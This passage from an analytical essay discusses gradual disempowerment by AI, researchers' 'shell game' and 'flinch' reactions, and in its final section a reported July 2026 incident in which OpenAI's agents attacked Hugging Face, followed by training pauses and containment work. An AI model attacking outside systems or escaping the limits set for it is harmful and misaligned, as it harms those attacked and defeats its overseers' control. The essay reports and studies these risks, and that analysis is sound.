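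David Manheim, a commenter, pointed out that people already lack this kind of control. In a liberal democracy, a majority that wants a company to turn off a data centre can't reliably make it happen, because the law protects the company. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that he tends to see the problem as a continuation of historical trends, whereas his co-author David Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant. If Krueger is right, researchers can already study the process in algorithmic trading and marketing, and have less reason to wait for stronger AI.

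Davidson's plan also relies on future AI to help. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, asks whom such AI would serve. He expects that by the time it exists, weaker AI will already have made people matter less inside the company or government that builds it. Kulveit agrees that the risk of a rapid loss of control is unacceptably large, and that the gradual problem matters most if a rapid loss doesn't happen first.

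Duvenaud considers it an open question whether problems of cooperation get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. For example, if several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats could find a treaty that none of the states' leaders had thought of. They could also race to make threats they can't take back, and the state with the weakest diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trick.

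I think Davidson is right that work can wait if it depends on details nobody can foresee, such as rules for an industry that doesn't exist yet. But some work loses its value if people postpone it. If nobody records how often officials overrule their software in 2026, researchers in 2036 won't be able to tell how much has changed. Laws may also be easier to pass while governments still need workers. Irwin and colleagues want legislators to pass a token tax early for this reason, and suggest that it could take effect only once AI produces transformative growth. Davidson's argument also depends on the process being slow. One reader of Kulveit's post warned that "gradual" suggests decades, although the change might take from a few months to several years.

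### Fields that pass the problem on

In his post, Kulveit also suggests why so few people work on the problem. When he tells people that automation could destroy their economic power, they often answer that the state will redistribute the wealth. When he explains why the state might stop responding to citizens, they say that democratic culture will restrain it. When he describes how culture might change, they look for an economic or political remedy. He calls this a shell game. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of them assume that some other institution still depends on people.

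Kulveit noticed that specialists were the most likely to take systems outside their own field for granted. An economist may know exactly how wages respond to automation but assume the legal system will keep working as it does now, and a lawyer may assume the same of the economy. Kulveit guesses that fewer than ten economists take gradual disempowerment seriously, and says it is hard to persuade a grant committee to fund a proposal that covers so many disciplines.

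Relying on another institution can be reasonable, as when a household relies on fire insurance, provided the same disaster doesn't also ruin the insurer. Likewise, relying on institutions for protection from AI works only if that protection ultimately rests on something AI hasn't weakened. Davidson's argument partly meets this test, because the few people who run the state can rely on aligned AI and their formal powers. Everyone else depends on the state continuing to protect people it no longer needs, and whether it would do so is the point in dispute.

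Kulveit describes another reaction as a flinch, in which intelligent listeners follow the argument, then turn to a more familiar danger or a side issue, such as whether machines will ever give massages as well as people do. He suspects that careers and institutions encourage this. The leading AI companies began with worries about technical safety and who would hold power, and they have little influence over the wider economy. His example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is specific about curing diseases but says only that society will need a conversation about how to organize the economy.

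Several readers of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* offered simpler explanations, which don't require anyone to be avoiding an uncomfortable truth. One had read the summary, found the scenario unlikely for a few quick reasons and stopped. Another said people see dozens of grand theories about AI and can't spend even ten minutes on each. A third thought other dangers seemed more real and easier to work on, and asked for detailed examples of how a state or a democracy might change over the next five years. Kulveit's evidence comes from his own conversations and can't rule these explanations out.

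One alignment researcher replied that the arguments were important and admitted not knowing how to refute them. The researcher had many ideas for technical work but none for this problem, and confessed to an impulse to dismiss it for that reason. The researcher still planned to continue with technical alignment, where progress was good, but thought others should consider switching. This suggests that a list of manageable projects might attract more people than a better argument.

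### Back to containment in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies faced a more immediate problem. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Both companies were working on containment, or keeping AI systems inside the limits people have set for them, which was a central concern of the sudden-takeover scenario.

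It is harder to tell whether this drew people, attention or money away from work on gradual problems. The San Diego and Berkeley workshops and Longview's deadline all came before the attack, so they aren't evidence of how funders and researchers reacted to it. If Duvenaud is right about skills, a security engineer who repairs a test environment wouldn't otherwise have been studying tax policy. Attention and money are easier to divert than people. A slow loss of influence gives a board nothing as definite to act on as an attack, which has a date, a victim and faults that engineers can fix.

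The incidents also call into question the gradual stories' assumption, noted by Jedlička, that AI progress will be uninterrupted. The pauses were short, but a series of worse incidents might lead governments to stop development for years. Containment would then have allowed more time for slower work on institutions, whether or not anyone had planned it.

Containment may in turn depend on solving the competition problem. In an earlier discussion of tests for sabotage by AI models, Duvenaud predicted that an AI company in crisis would find that it could use a model safely only with very expensive precautions or an unacceptable amount of oversight, while its competitors were about to release something similar anyway. Better security research could make the precautions cheaper. If they still cost too much, the company would face the same choice as the firms in Critch's race, and would need an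 agreement or a law that also bound its rivals.
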